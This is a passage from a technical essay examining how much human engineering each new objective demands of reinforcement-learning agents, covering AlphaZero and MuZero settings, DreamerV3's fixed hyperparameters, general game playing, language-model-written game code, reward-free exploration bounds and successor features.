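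Open-source projects outside DeepMind have rebuilt these systems. KataGo, LeelaZero and ELF OpenGo apply AlphaZero's method mainly to Go, and Leela Chess Zero applies it to chess. *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) compared several versions of AlphaZero and MuZero on 9×9 Go, Othello and Atari games, using one machine with four GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards and much smaller networks than DeepMind's. Its standard AlphaZero run for Othello played 600,000 games and took about 31.5 hours, or 126 card-hours. The games were simpler and the networks weaker than in the 2017 runs, so this doesn't show that those runs could be repeated with so little computing, but a small laboratory could run experiments of this kind.

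Wu and colleagues also tested Gumbel AlphaZero, which uses less compute for search and has a MuZero counterpart. Ordinary AlphaZero is guaranteed to improve its policy only if each search tries every legal move. An empty 9×9 Go board offers 82 moves, including passing, so a search with 16 simulations can't try them all. The Gumbel method first draws a few candidate moves at random, favouring those that the policy rates highly. With enough simulations, it tests them in rounds and drops the worse half after each, so eight candidates become four, then two, then one. It trains the policy on the estimated values of the moves instead of on how often the search visited them. The method guarantees an improvement if the value estimates are accurate, even with only two simulations.

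The times for Othello show how much faster this is:

| Method | Simulations per move | Time for 60,000 steps | Steps in about 31.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 200 | 31.5 hours | 60,000 |
| Gumbel AlphaZero | 16 | 3.4 hours | 560,000 |
| Gumbel AlphaZero | 2 | 1.9 hours | 972,000 |

With two simulations, each training step took about a sixteenth of the compute. But a network trained that way for 60,000 steps was weaker than the standard one, and it needed roughly the full 31.5 hours to catch up. The version with 16 simulations was still slightly behind then. Both Gumbel versions were slightly ahead during the first five hours, so the method saves time when moderate skill is enough, but it saved almost no time in reaching the final strength in this experiment.

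Wu and colleagues report nearly the same scores as the original MuZero in seven Atari games, using 15 million frames instead of 20 billion. Five of these are real successes: Boxing, Enduro, Freeway, Hero and Pong. In the other two, the original MuZero had done poorly, scoring worse than random play in Solaris and reaching only 22% of the human level in Private Eye. Results across all 57 games were much weaker. One of their Gumbel versions averaged 396% of the human level, compared with 4,999% for the original MuZero.

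An improvement to the algorithm also doesn't help equally in every game. Wu and colleagues tried starting with two simulations per move and increasing the number to 200 late in training, with the same total as a constant 16, reasoning that looking ahead is of little use while the network's evaluations are still poor. This produced stronger players in Go and Othello. In the Atari games, where the number rose from 2 to 50, the average score fell from 396% to 360%, and the new schedule did better in only 25 of the 57 games. Another change, which assigns an estimated value instead of zero to moves the search hasn't tried, helped in Go and in the four Atari games they tested but not in Othello. Somebody still has to find out which settings suit each new game, and that work counts toward the game's c.

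## How much is still set by hand for each domain?

Each additional game takes human work as well as chip-hours. People have to put the game into a form the program can use, choose settings for the learning algorithm and often build the environment in which it practises. If every new objective needed a team of engineers, the system as a whole would depend on them, even if the learning algorithm were general.

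### What AlphaZero's designers supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they gave AlphaZero about each game. Most of it is the rules, which also determine the form of the network's input and output.

The input is a stack of planes, which are grids the same size as the board. In chess, for example, one plane marks the squares that hold the player's own knights. Go uses 17 planes, chess 119 and shogi 362. In chess, each of the last eight positions takes up 12 planes for the pieces and 2 for repeated positions, and another 7 planes cover information such as castling rights and the number of moves without progress.

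The chess output has 73 planes of 64 squares, which allows 4,672 possible moves. The square identifies the piece to pick up and the plane identifies where it goes. Of these planes, 56 cover moves of one to seven squares in eight directions, 8 cover knight moves, and 9 cover pawns that promote to something other than a queen. Shogi has 139 planes of 81 squares, or 11,259 moves. The Go output is a list of the 361 points on the board and the option to pass.

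Silver and colleagues also tried using a plain list of moves as the output for chess and shogi. Training was slightly slower, but the final result was almost identical. The board-shaped output was therefore a convenience, though somebody still had to write the list of moves.

Two other settings are single numbers. AlphaZero adds random noise to its policy at the start of each search so that it sometimes examines moves it would otherwise ignore. The parameter that controls how widely the noise is spread was 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. The other setting was a limit on game length, based on how long games usually last. Chess and shogi games that passed the limit counted as draws, while Go games were scored as they stood.

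AlphaZero's designers also removed some knowledge of Go. AlphaGo Zero had turned each position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't change who is winning in Go. AlphaZero doesn't do this, because it would be wrong for chess, but it still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

### From board games to Atari

MuZero had to cope with a bigger change, from board games to video games. Schrittwieser and colleagues used the same basic algorithm for both but changed several settings:

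| Setting | Board games | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Network input | Last 8 positions (100 in chess) | Last 32 screen images and 32 actions |
| Simulations per search | 800 | 50 |
| Discount | 1 | 0.997 |
| Values and rewards | Used as they are | Compressed, roughly to their square root |
| Target for the value estimate | Final result | Next 10 rewards plus an estimate of the rest |
| Choice of stored positions for training | All equally likely | Larger errors more likely |

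Some of these differences reflect the environment. Chess needs 100 past positions because a game is drawn after fifty moves by each side without progress, and eight positions aren't enough to show when that is about to happen. AlphaZero's inputs included a counter for this.

The discount and the compression depend on the objective. Board games need no discount because a win is worth the same however long it takes. In Atari, with a discount of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its undiscounted value. Board-game results lie between −1 and 1, but Atari scores can reach hundreds of thousands. The compression reduces a score of 10,000 to about 109.

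Schrittwieser and colleagues designed MuZero so that a programmer doesn't have to set the range of values for each game. MuZero's search has to weigh values against probabilities, which is difficult if the values have no fixed range, so it rescales them using the lowest and highest values it has found so far in the search. A programmer could enter each game's maximum score instead, but that would add knowledge specific to the game.

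### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that DeepMind understated how much it had built into its Go programs. Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, was responding to DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero started as a blank slate. He describes cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be tiny. DeepMind's programs had several things built in rather than learned through reinforcement learning: tree search, the rules, the structure of the board, and convolution, a network design that recognises the same pattern anywhere on the board.

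Marcus compares these programs with DeepMind's 2015 Atari system, which had no rules, no tree search and no representation of the game beyond the screen, the score and the joystick. He assumes it could not have learned to play top-level Go, and infers that the extra structure explains part of AlphaGo's success. He had no experiment to confirm this. He also predicts that a system able to handle both kinds of game would need more built-in machinery than the existing systems for either one.

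MuZero, released the following year, supports only part of Marcus's argument. It handled both kinds of game with less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero, because it was given the legal moves for the current position but had to learn what they would lead to. However, it kept tree search and convolution. Muesli's results on Atari and Go also fit his view that tree search matters more for board games.

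One reply to Marcus is that few settings differ between games, and that these take little effort to set and can mostly be derived from the rules. A program could play random games to count the legal moves and measure how long games last, then use the results to set the exploration noise and the length limit. It could also build the input planes from a list of the pieces. Programs that receive only a formal description of a game already have to do something like this.

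This reply doesn't cover tree search and convolution, which took decades of research. But they are the same for every board game, so they belong to F, the one-off work of inventing the algorithm. Marcus's argument would be more damaging if each new class of task needed another invention on that scale. He expects many would. For example, he thinks tasks that involve forming coalitions would need a theory of other people's minds.

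Marcus also points out that AlphaZero might need retraining from scratch to play on a different board or to try to lose instead of win. The difference between these cases matters for the orthogonality thesis, because only the second changes the goal. A new board requires new planes and a new list of moves. To make AlphaZero try to lose, the programmer has to change only the scoring and can keep the same planes, moves and exploration noise. Most of the knowledge that Silver and colleagues list describes the environment, so people wouldn't have to supply it again for each new goal.

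### One configuration for 150 tasks

DreamerV3 provides a much broader test of whether one learner can work without adjustment. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) applied it to more than 150 tasks in eight domains. They used the same hyperparameters throughout. These are settings people choose before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the network's weights).

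DreamerV3 trains a world model, a value function and a policy. The policy trains on short sequences of events that the world model predicts, and then acts without search. Unlike MuZero's model, DreamerV3's world model also learns to reconstruct what the agent observes, so training would encourage it to represent the lamp in the corridor example even if the lamp had no effect on the reward.

A major obstacle to fixed settings is that rewards vary so much in size. If one task pays 0.1 for a success and another pays 100,000, a learning rate that suits the first may make training on the second unstable. DreamerV3 therefore has its networks predict a compressed version of large quantities:

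symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

This hardly changes 0.1, which becomes 0.095, but it reduces 100 to 4.6 and a million to 13.8.

The scale of rewards also affects exploration. The policy gets a small bonus for varied behaviour, which would be negligible in a game with scores in the thousands. DreamerV3 therefore divides its returns (the total rewards it expects) by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles. If that range is less than 1, it doesn't scale them, so an agent that has found almost no reward keeps exploring instead of magnifying random differences. These two techniques automate adjustments that people would otherwise have to make when the objective changed.

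*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, gives detailed results. Each agent trained on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The table shows five of the eight domains.

| Domain | Tasks | Steps of experience | GPU-days per agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 | 200 million | 7.7 | Better than MuZero |
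| ProcGen, games with random levels | 16 | 50 million | 16.1 | Equal to a tuned specialist |
| DMLab, tasks in 3D worlds | 30 | 100 million | 2.9 | Better than specialists with ten times the experience |
| Control from camera images | 20 | 1 million | 0.1 | Better than the previous best |
| Minecraft | 1 | 100 million | 8.9 | First to find diamonds from scratch without human data |

DreamerV3 also clearly beat PPO, a popular general-purpose algorithm, in every domain, even though Hafner and colleagues had chosen PPO's fixed settings to work well across all of them. Minecraft is probably the best evidence that DreamerV3's settings carry over, because training takes so long that extensive tuning would have been difficult. Every DreamerV3 agent found at least one diamond during training, while no agent trained with any of three other algorithms did, even though two of those algorithms had been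 tuned for the game. But even at the end of training, DreamerV3 found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes.

DreamerV3 could not learn every objective with fixed settings. It scored 1,852 in Montezuma's Revenge, which is higher than MuZero's score but less than half the human score, and it did much worse than random play at Skiing. It also had to learn each task separately, so training one agent for each of the 57 Atari games would take about 440 GPU-days.

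A few settings varied between domains. The network had 12 million parameters for the two sets of control tasks and 200 million elsewhere. The system ran 1, 16 or 64 copies of the environment at once, and each chosen action lasted one, two or four steps. The replay ratio, roughly how many times the system trains on each step of experience, ranged from 32 to 1,024. Hafner and colleagues chose it to suit the amount of experience each benchmark allowed. They report that the number of copies made little difference and that the smaller network did equally well on the control tasks, so most of these choices seem to concern speed and budget.

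DreamerV3 builds on a long history of human work. The first version handled only continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, and the second reached human level on Atari. For the third, Hafner and colleagues tried other ways of balancing reward and exploration but could not find settings that worked across domains. Much of the tuning that people would otherwise have repeated for each task became part of F.

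### Do settings usually carry over?

Older algorithms do much worse with fixed settings. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that the best hyperparameters can vary greatly from one Atari game to the next. This casts doubt on the common practice of tuning an agent on three to five games before testing it on all of them. The paper concludes that a single set of hyperparameters "will never suffice" for strong performance in every environment.

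*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for DQN, the algorithm behind DeepMind's 2015 Atari system. With 250 runs for every combination of algorithm, environment and setting, it found no learning rate at which DQN solved most of the environments. Anyone who tested DQN only on three popular simple tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, might have concluded that the learning rate hardly mattered.

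Task difficulty seems to matter in robotics too. In *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026), results for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, depended heavily on the settings, while results for balancing a pendulum were stable across most of the range. However, *Flying on Imagination* (2026) tested world models like DreamerV3's for drone navigation and found that, after an initial search for good settings, one configuration worked in several environments without retuning.

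These findings are compatible with DreamerV3's success, which shows that one configuration can beat many specialized algorithms, but not that it is the best possible configuration for each task. The claim that no single set of hyperparameters will ever suffice goes beyond the evidence, which comes from algorithms that weren't designed to be as robust as DreamerV3. Like the training figures for AlphaZero and MuZero, these studies can't separate the effect of a new goal from that of a new environment.

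### What a self-sufficient agent would have to do

In these examples, people describe the task, tune the learner, and build the simulator and the reward. An agent without engineers would not have to do all three equally often.

An agent might need to describe its inputs and outputs only once. A robot has the same cameras and joints whether it is making paperclips or tea, just as MuZero received the same kind of screen images and chose from the same joystick actions in all 57 Atari games.

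Tuning could take a lot of compute, because testing a setting properly may require a whole training run. Trying 20 settings for one of MuZero's Atari games would raise the compute needed from 480 TPU-hours to 9,600. A self-sufficient agent would need either a learner as robust as DreamerV3 or a way to improve its own learning. Researchers have begun to automate such improvement by training systems to discover update rules.

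Building the simulator and the reward may be the hardest manual work to eliminate. For Minecraft, Hafner and colleagues modified an existing research version of the game after people played it and found faults. Episodes ended as soon as the player broke the diamond ore, often before the player picked up the diamond and earned the reward. Jumping required holding a key for longer than one step, so they made the program keep the key pressed for 200 milliseconds. Like earlier researchers, they also made blocks easier to break, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random rarely holds a key down long enough to break one.

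The reward also contained human knowledge about which subgoals were useful. The agent earned a point for each of twelve items on the way to a diamond, beginning with a log and including a stone pickaxe and an iron pickaxe. It also saw which items it had already obtained. The algorithm itself had no settings specific to Minecraft.

Companies also improve language models through reinforcement learning, and there too somebody has to supply tasks and a way to score the answers. A program can easily check a sum, but scoring a business plan is much harder.

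An agent may be able to learn its own simulator. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain Minecraft diamonds entirely from recorded data by practising inside its own world model. But a model that predicts what will happen does not determine which outcomes are worth pursuing or which intermediate steps deserve a reward. An agent whose final goal was to own a diamond would have to work out for itself that it needed an iron pickaxe. Once it knew how to make one, it could use that knowledge for any other goal that required mining.

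## Can a program play a new game from its rules alone?

General game playing is a branch of AI research that rules out most of this human help. A program receives the rules of a game it has never seen, gets time to prepare, and then plays without anyone adjusting it. The field developed around an annual contest run by Stanford University's logic group. *General Game Playing* (Genesereth, Love and Pell, 2005) announced the contest with a prize of $10,000. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules*, the preparation time, called the start clock, lasts five or ten minutes, and a program then has one minute for each move.

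### Rules written as logic

The organisers write the rules in the Game Description Language (GDL), which describes a game as a set of logical statements. Here are three of the rules for tic-tac-toe that Björnsson and Finnsson (2009) print in *CADIAPLAYER*:

```
(<= (legal ?w (mark ?x ?y))
    (true (cell ?x ?y b))
    (true (control ?w)))

(<= (goal xplayer 100)
    (line x))

(<= terminal
    (line x))
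```

The symbol `<=` means "if", and a question mark shows that a letter is a variable. The first rule lets player w mark a square if the square is blank (b) and it is w's turn. The second gives the X player 100 points, the maximum, for a line of Xs, and the third ends the game when such a line exists. During contests, the organisers disguise words like "cell" and "mark" so that programs can't use their meanings.

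Swapping the scores in the goal rules is enough to turn this into a game in which completing a line loses. Like the agent with a replaceable goal, a program that can read GDL will accept any objective the language can express, but playing well within the time limit is hard.

### Heuristics made in minutes

The first competitors relied on heuristics that a program can calculate for almost any game, such as the number of legal moves available or how closely a position resembles a winning one. Cluneplayer, the winner in 2005, played practice games during the start clock to work out how much weight to give each heuristic.

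This method could go badly wrong. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes the last game of the 2006 contest, a version of checkers in which Cluneplayer had put a lot of weight on limiting its opponent's moves. Players had to capture whenever they could, so the best way to do this was to give away pieces, usually without being able to recapture. Fluxplayer, which derived its heuristics from structures it detected in the rules, won that year.

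CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, managed without an evaluation function. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many imaginary games from the current position to the end and averages the scores. As it does so, it builds a tree of the positions it has visited. Inside the tree, it chooses the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Here Q is the move's average score so far, N(s) is the number of visits to position s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried the move there. The second term favours moves the program has rarely tried. Suppose it has visited a position 100 times, trying one move 60 times for an average of 55 points and another 10 times for an average of 45. With C set to 40, as in Björnsson and Finnsson's experiments, the first move gets a value of about 66 and the second about 72, so the program tries the second again. This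 selection rule is called UCT.

Outside the tree, plain UCT picks moves at random. CadiaPlayer instead recorded each move's average score across all the positions in which it had tried the move, and favoured moves with high averages, on the assumption that a capture that works in one position will often work in similar ones. Björnsson and Finnsson tested the change with ten seconds of preparation and ten seconds per move. The new version won 89% of its games against plain UCT at Breakthrough, a game in which players race to get a piece across the board. It won 59% at Othello and 49% at Connect Four, where few moves are good in most positions. CadiaPlayer was learning a simple heuristic for each game while playing it.

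In the second half of the 2007 preliminaries, CadiaPlayer scored over 85% of the available points, while its closest rivals all scored well under 70%. It won the title that year and again in 2008 and 2012. The University of New South Wales lists Ary, TurboTurtle and Sancho as the other winners between 2009 and 2014. The contest also included demonstration matches between a computer and a person. The person won the first, but Genesereth and Björnsson report that computers had won all the others by 2012.

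These results compare general players with each other and with a few people, not with the best program for each game. CadiaPlayer was clearly weak at some chess-like games, where random play can go on for a very long time without making progress. Björnsson and Finnsson thought a program might need an evaluation function to play them well. CadiaPlayer also couldn't solve complex puzzles. For these, Björnsson and Finnsson tried to derive heuristics automatically by problem relaxation, the method in the earlier maze example, but they dropped it during the 2008 preliminaries because it wasn't efficient or reliable enough across different games.

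### AlphaZero without a hand-built network

AlphaZero's designers had to work out its inputs and outputs for each game. Goldwaser and Thielscher (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing*, automated that step. Their program converts a GDL description into a network of true-or-false nodes that represent facts about the position and the logic of the rules. It then feeds all the nodes, between 1,000 and 5,000 in the games they tested, into a neural network and sets the size of that neural network automatically.

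They also removed AlphaZero's assumption that two players take turns and one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player has its own policy and its own estimate of the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the system can handle cooperation, simultaneous moves and more than two players.

Goldwaser and Thielscher tuned their system's settings on Connect Four and kept them for three other games. The opponent was plain UCT, and both programs had two seconds per move. At Breakthrough, the system won 49 or 50 of 50 games after training on 400 games of self-play. The training took just over ten hours on a desktop processor and one GTX 780 Ti graphics card, but the system was comfortably ahead after an hour. In a three-player version of Pacman, it learned to play the ghosts very well and Pacman much less well, but it still did better than UCT overall. It never beat UCT at Babel, in which three players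 cooperate to build a tower.

Breakthrough was a favourable test, since CadiaPlayer had already beaten plain UCT at the game by a wide margin, on a larger board and without training a neural network. Even so, an hour is six times the longest start clock. Goldwaser and Thielscher thought faster hardware could close the gap, and argued that what counts as general game playing shouldn't depend on a contest's time limit. Their experiments, though now mainly of historical interest, show that software could do much of this encoding work.

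### A language model writes the game

A newer approach is to give a large language model the rules and have it write the game as a program. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a plain-English description of each game and records of five played games. The model wrote Python code for the legal moves, their effects and the scoring. Automatic tests compared the code's predictions with the recorded games, and the model was shown any errors and tried again, up to 500 times. Monte Carlo tree search then used the finished program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations per move.

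Lehrach and colleagues tested this agent on ten games, four of which they had invented. Its opponents included Gemini choosing moves directly and a player that ran the same kind of search with the true rules. The table covers the seven games that end in a win, a loss or a draw. Each match was 200 games, and each side went first in half of them.

| Game | Calls to the model | Won–lost against Gemini | Gemini's forfeits | Won–lost against search with true rules |
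|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 2 | 5–0 | 0 | 0–0 |
| Connect Four | 2 | 200–0 | 3 | 97–103 |
| Backgammon | 17 | 200–0 | 200 | 15–185 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (invented) | 2.4 | 182–17 | 0 | 125–75 |
| Generalised chess (invented) | 5 | 200–0 | 189 | 67–60 |
| Quadranto (invented) | 6 | 166–26 | 16 | 17–10 |
| Hand of war (invented) | 144 | 68–118 | 16 | 51–133 |

Lehrach and colleagues report that their agent matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games, losing only at Hand of war. But forfeits make some of these wins much less meaningful. A player forfeits if it fails to make a legal move, and nobody told the players which moves were legal. Gemini forfeited every game of backgammon and nearly every game of generalised chess, so those wins are very weak evidence of better strategy. Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are better evidence, because the agent won convincingly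 with few or no forfeits.

The comparison with the true rules is a better test of the code. The agent did about as well as its opponent at Connect Four and generalised chess, but it lost 185 games of backgammon, even though its code predicted over 99.9% of test transitions correctly. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that neither side clearly won any game without hidden information.

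Games with hidden information were harder. The language model also has to write code that guesses what a player can't see, such as an opponent's cards. At Hand of war, the agent lost to a player that moved at random, by 119 games to 66. A version that guessed the hidden state differently beat the random player easily, so the guessing code was probably the problem. The worst failure was gin rummy, where the model used all 500 attempts and still got roughly a fifth to a quarter of the test transitions wrong. The agent then forfeited 94% of its games against a player that searched using the true rules, and beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited even more often.

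### Can language models write the heuristics too?

Lehrach and colleagues also asked the model to write several value functions for each game, and the agent chose the best by running a tournament inside its own version of the game. This is close to what a defender of meta-level generality would want, but the value functions helped in only two of the ten games, generalised tic-tac-toe and a bargaining game. In the others, search with random playouts did just as well without them.

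*Merge and Conquer* (2025) shows that revising an evaluation function can also make it worse. In that experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly revised one for 2048, a sliding-number puzzle, after seeing the results of ten games. The scores improved but then fell rapidly, so the researchers added a step that went back to an earlier version, usually one of the better ones, after every five revisions.

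In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models develop search code for use in any game, along with heuristics written from each game's rules. The resulting search methods ranked near the top against 15 established versions of Monte Carlo tree search, including on games that were not used during development. The search code only needs to be developed once, but each new game still needs its own heuristics.

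### When nearly perfect code loses

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) offers a possible explanation for results like the one in backgammon. The study used a small board game with a tiebreak based on the pieces each side had left. The tiebreak decided only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent players. A program that left out the tiebreak passed every test and was right about at least 98% of the positions its search visited. It still scored 40%, compared with 49.5% for a program with the full rules.

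Aguilar Martín estimates the danger from a missing rule as

danger = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ

where play cost is how much the error lowers the win rate, r is the probability that the rule comes up in a random game, and N is the number of games used for testing. With r at 2.5% and only five random games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, there would be an 88% chance of missing the rule. With 200 games, the chance would be below 1%.

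The missing tiebreak was part of the objective, since it determined who won. The language models in these experiments coded the tiebreak correctly when the written rules included it, but didn't work it out from examples, no matter how many they received. If that is typical, preparing for a new game takes little work only when someone has written down the full objective.

*Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports much more success with unstated rules. It tested a coding agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid-based games that hide both their rules and their goals. The agent explored each game, wrote a program to predict what would happen and corrected the program whenever a prediction failed. The underlying model scored 7.8% when it played directly and 93.3% with this method. Choosing its own experiments may have helped the agent, though the models and games also differ from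 Aguilar Martín's. Skoutnev and colleagues found that modelling how a game worked was easier than inferring its goal.

### Preparation and playing strength

No common opponent links these systems, so the last column of this table is only a rough guide.

| System | Preparation for a new game | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| CadiaPlayer | Seconds to minutes | Best general player in three contests, but weak at complex puzzles |
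| Goldwaser and Thielscher's system | 1 to 10 hours on one graphics card for Breakthrough | Far ahead of plain UCT at Breakthrough, behind it at Babel |
| Code world models | 2 to 17 model calls for most games, 500 for gin rummy | Close to search with the true rules in several games, poor at gin rummy |
| AlphaZero | 45,000 TPU-hours of self-play for chess | Beat the best conventional chess program |

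Methods with little preparation need extra search on every move to gain strength that AlphaZero would get from training. CadiaPlayer, for example, won between 63% and 78% of its games against an identical copy with half the thinking time. Relying on search makes sense for a game played once, but not for one played a million times. It also works best in fairly small games. In 2009, Go programs based on Monte Carlo tree search still depended heavily on built-in knowledge of Go to guide their simulations.

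Lehrach and colleagues tried moving some of the work back into preparation by training a policy for 10 million steps inside the code for each game. In the games without hidden information, the policy was usually weaker than search. It did better at Hand of war and bargaining.

### Does pretraining hide the real cost?

Learning Connect Four took only two calls to Gemini, but the language model had already trained on an enormous amount of text and code, including many programs that play Connect Four. Pretraining is shared across games, so it belongs in F, with the work of inventing the algorithm. Anyone who already has the model can therefore add the next game with little extra work. The two calls would be a misleading estimate only for a system that started with no knowledge, as AlphaZero did.

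The result would also be misleading if the model were mostly recalling games it had seen. The invented games are some evidence against this. The model needed about five calls for generalised chess and six for Quadranto, but it still failed at gin rummy after 500, even though people have written about gin rummy for decades. The complexity of the rules seems to have mattered more than whether the game was new. But generalised chess is related to chess, and ten games are too few to settle the question.

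A fairer comparison with CadiaPlayer would disguise the words in the rules, as the contest organisers did. Gemini's rules were in ordinary English, where words like "capture" and "discard" convey a lot about how games work. If Gemini needed many more calls when those words were replaced with meaningless ones, the low number of calls would apply mainly to objectives that resemble things people have already described.

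## Can one round of learning serve every reward function?

A robot new to a building could spend a week exploring it before anyone gives it a job. If it learned enough about the doors, lifts and corridors, it might be able to start any job immediately, so it would learn once per building instead of once per objective. AlphaZero, MuZero and DreamerV3, by contrast, start learning only after someone has chosen the reward.

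### How much exploration is enough?

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. First the agent explores without reward and records what follows from each action. Then it receives a reward function and has to find a good policy from its records alone. The environment has S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is good enough if its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

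Their algorithm makes each state a temporary goal. It gives a reward of 1 for being in that state at a particular step and uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that reach it. It can ignore states that no policy has more than a tiny chance of reaching, because they hardly affect any score. The agent then follows a random mixture of the learned policies and estimates the transition probabilities from the results.

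*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) considers N rewards instead of all possible ones. The table gives the number of episodes needed in each case, leaving out constants and some logarithms. The last column compares the minimums for S = 1,000 and N = 100.

| Objectives | Proven to be enough | Proven minimum | Minimum relative to one reward |
|---|---|---|---|
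| One reward | H²SA/ε² | H²SA/ε² | 1 |
| N rewards | H⁵SA log N/ε² | H²SA log N/ε² | 4.6 |
| All rewards | H⁵S²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² | 1,000 |

Learning 100 rewards separately would take 100 times as much experience as learning one. Exploring once for all 100 might take about five times as much, because the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6. Preparing for every possible reward takes as much experience as learning 1,000 rewards separately.

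The extra factor of S arises because the transition table has S²A entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Someone choosing the reward after exploration could pick one that is high exactly where the estimates are wrong, so a guarantee for every reward requires the whole table to be accurate. If the rewards don't depend on the errors, most of the errors tend to cancel.

The horizon H makes the comparison less favourable. With ten steps per episode, H⁵ is 1,000 times H², so the guarantee for 100 rewards is about 4,600 times the minimum for one. That is worse than learning the 100 rewards separately with the best single-reward algorithm. The extra factor of 1,000 probably doesn't come from learning without a reward, because Zhang and colleagues adapted their algorithm from a single-reward algorithm whose guarantee also contains H⁵. Relative to that algorithm, the experience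 needed grows in proportion to log N + ι, where ι stands for the other logarithms. If ι is 40, a plausible value for a world of this size, going from one reward to 100 adds only about 12%.

The guarantee from Jin and colleagues also has a second term, S⁴AH⁷/ε. It matters less as ε shrinks, but for S = 1,000 and H = 10 it is the larger term unless ε is below about 10⁻⁸. Later algorithms do better. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) quotes a bound for all rewards that has no such term and two fewer factors of H than the bound it quotes for Zhang and colleagues. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) makes the stronger claim in its title for linear Markov decision processes, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features.

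All these bounds measure experience, not computation, and the agent still has to plan for each new reward. With 1,000 states, ten actions and ten steps, an exact plan takes about 100 million multiplications, which is easy for a computer. But AlphaZero used 45,000 TPU-hours of self-play for chess, even though it started with the rules. Reward-free exploration only spares an agent from re-learning how its environment works, which AlphaZero never had to learn. To avoid re-learning heuristics, an agent would also have to prepare its values and policies in advance.

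### Successor features

One way to do this is to make the goal an input to the value function. This universal value function could take a cell of the corridor and a goal cell, and return 0.9 to the power of the distance between them. Its usefulness depends on which goals its inputs can describe. Touati and Ollivier (*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, 2021) point out that learning to reach any single target does not prepare an agent to reach the nearer of two targets, or to reach a target while avoiding certain places.

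Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe goals more flexibly. They write the reward for a step as a weighted sum of features φ, which are measurable facts about that step:

r = φ · w

The weights w express the goal. For each policy, the agent learns successor features ψ, the discounted total of each feature that it can expect if it takes a given action and then follows the policy. The value of that choice, Q, is then

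Q = ψ · w

The successor features depend on the environment and the policy, but not on the weights w. When w changes, the agent can therefore re-evaluate all its old policies without further experience.

Suppose the seven-cell corridor has an apple in cell 1, a puddle in cell 2 and a coffee in cell 7, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either end. An agent in cell 4 knows two policies, always going left and always going right. The features are apple, coffee and puddle, in that order.

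| Policy from cell 4 | ψ | Value if w = (1, 0.5, 0) | Value if w = (1, 0.5, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | (0.73, 0, 0.81) | 0.73 | −0.08 |
| Always right | (0, 0.73, 0) | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The agent should go left for the apple if its reward function doesn't penalize getting wet, and right for the coffee if it penalizes puddles heavily.

The agent can also do better than any policy it has stored. In generalised policy improvement, the agent works out at every step how well each old policy would do after each possible action, then takes the action with the best result. Suppose both the apple and the coffee become poisonous, so w = (−1, −1, 0). Each old policy scores −0.73 from cell 4, but taking one step left and then always going right delays the poison and scores −0.59. At cell 3 the best action is another step left, and at cell 2 it is to turn back. The agent therefore moves between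 cells 2 and 3 forever and never gets poisoned, although neither old policy avoids the poison.

Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward this method can lose compared with the best policy for the new task:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance + ε)

Here γ is the discount, φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector, distance is how far the new w is from the nearest w for which the agent has an optimal policy, and ε now stands for the error in its value estimates. An agent should therefore do well on a goal close to one it has already learned. But the guarantee can be very weak. For the agent penalized for puddles, the nearest old goal is the apple alone, at a distance of 1.12. With perfect estimates, the limit on its loss is then about 22, though it actually loses nothing when it starts from cell 4.

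In one experiment, an agent collected objects in four rooms while the values of three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps, creating 250 tasks in all. Agents with successor features earned more than twice as much reward per task as an agent that reused old policies in a simpler way. That agent earned about twice as much as one using ordinary Q-learning. The agents with successor features still learned new ones for each task, but they started from a better position.

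### When the features miss the goal

If someone rewards the corridor agent for standing in cell 4, none of its three features captures that reward. The best-fitting weights are all zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

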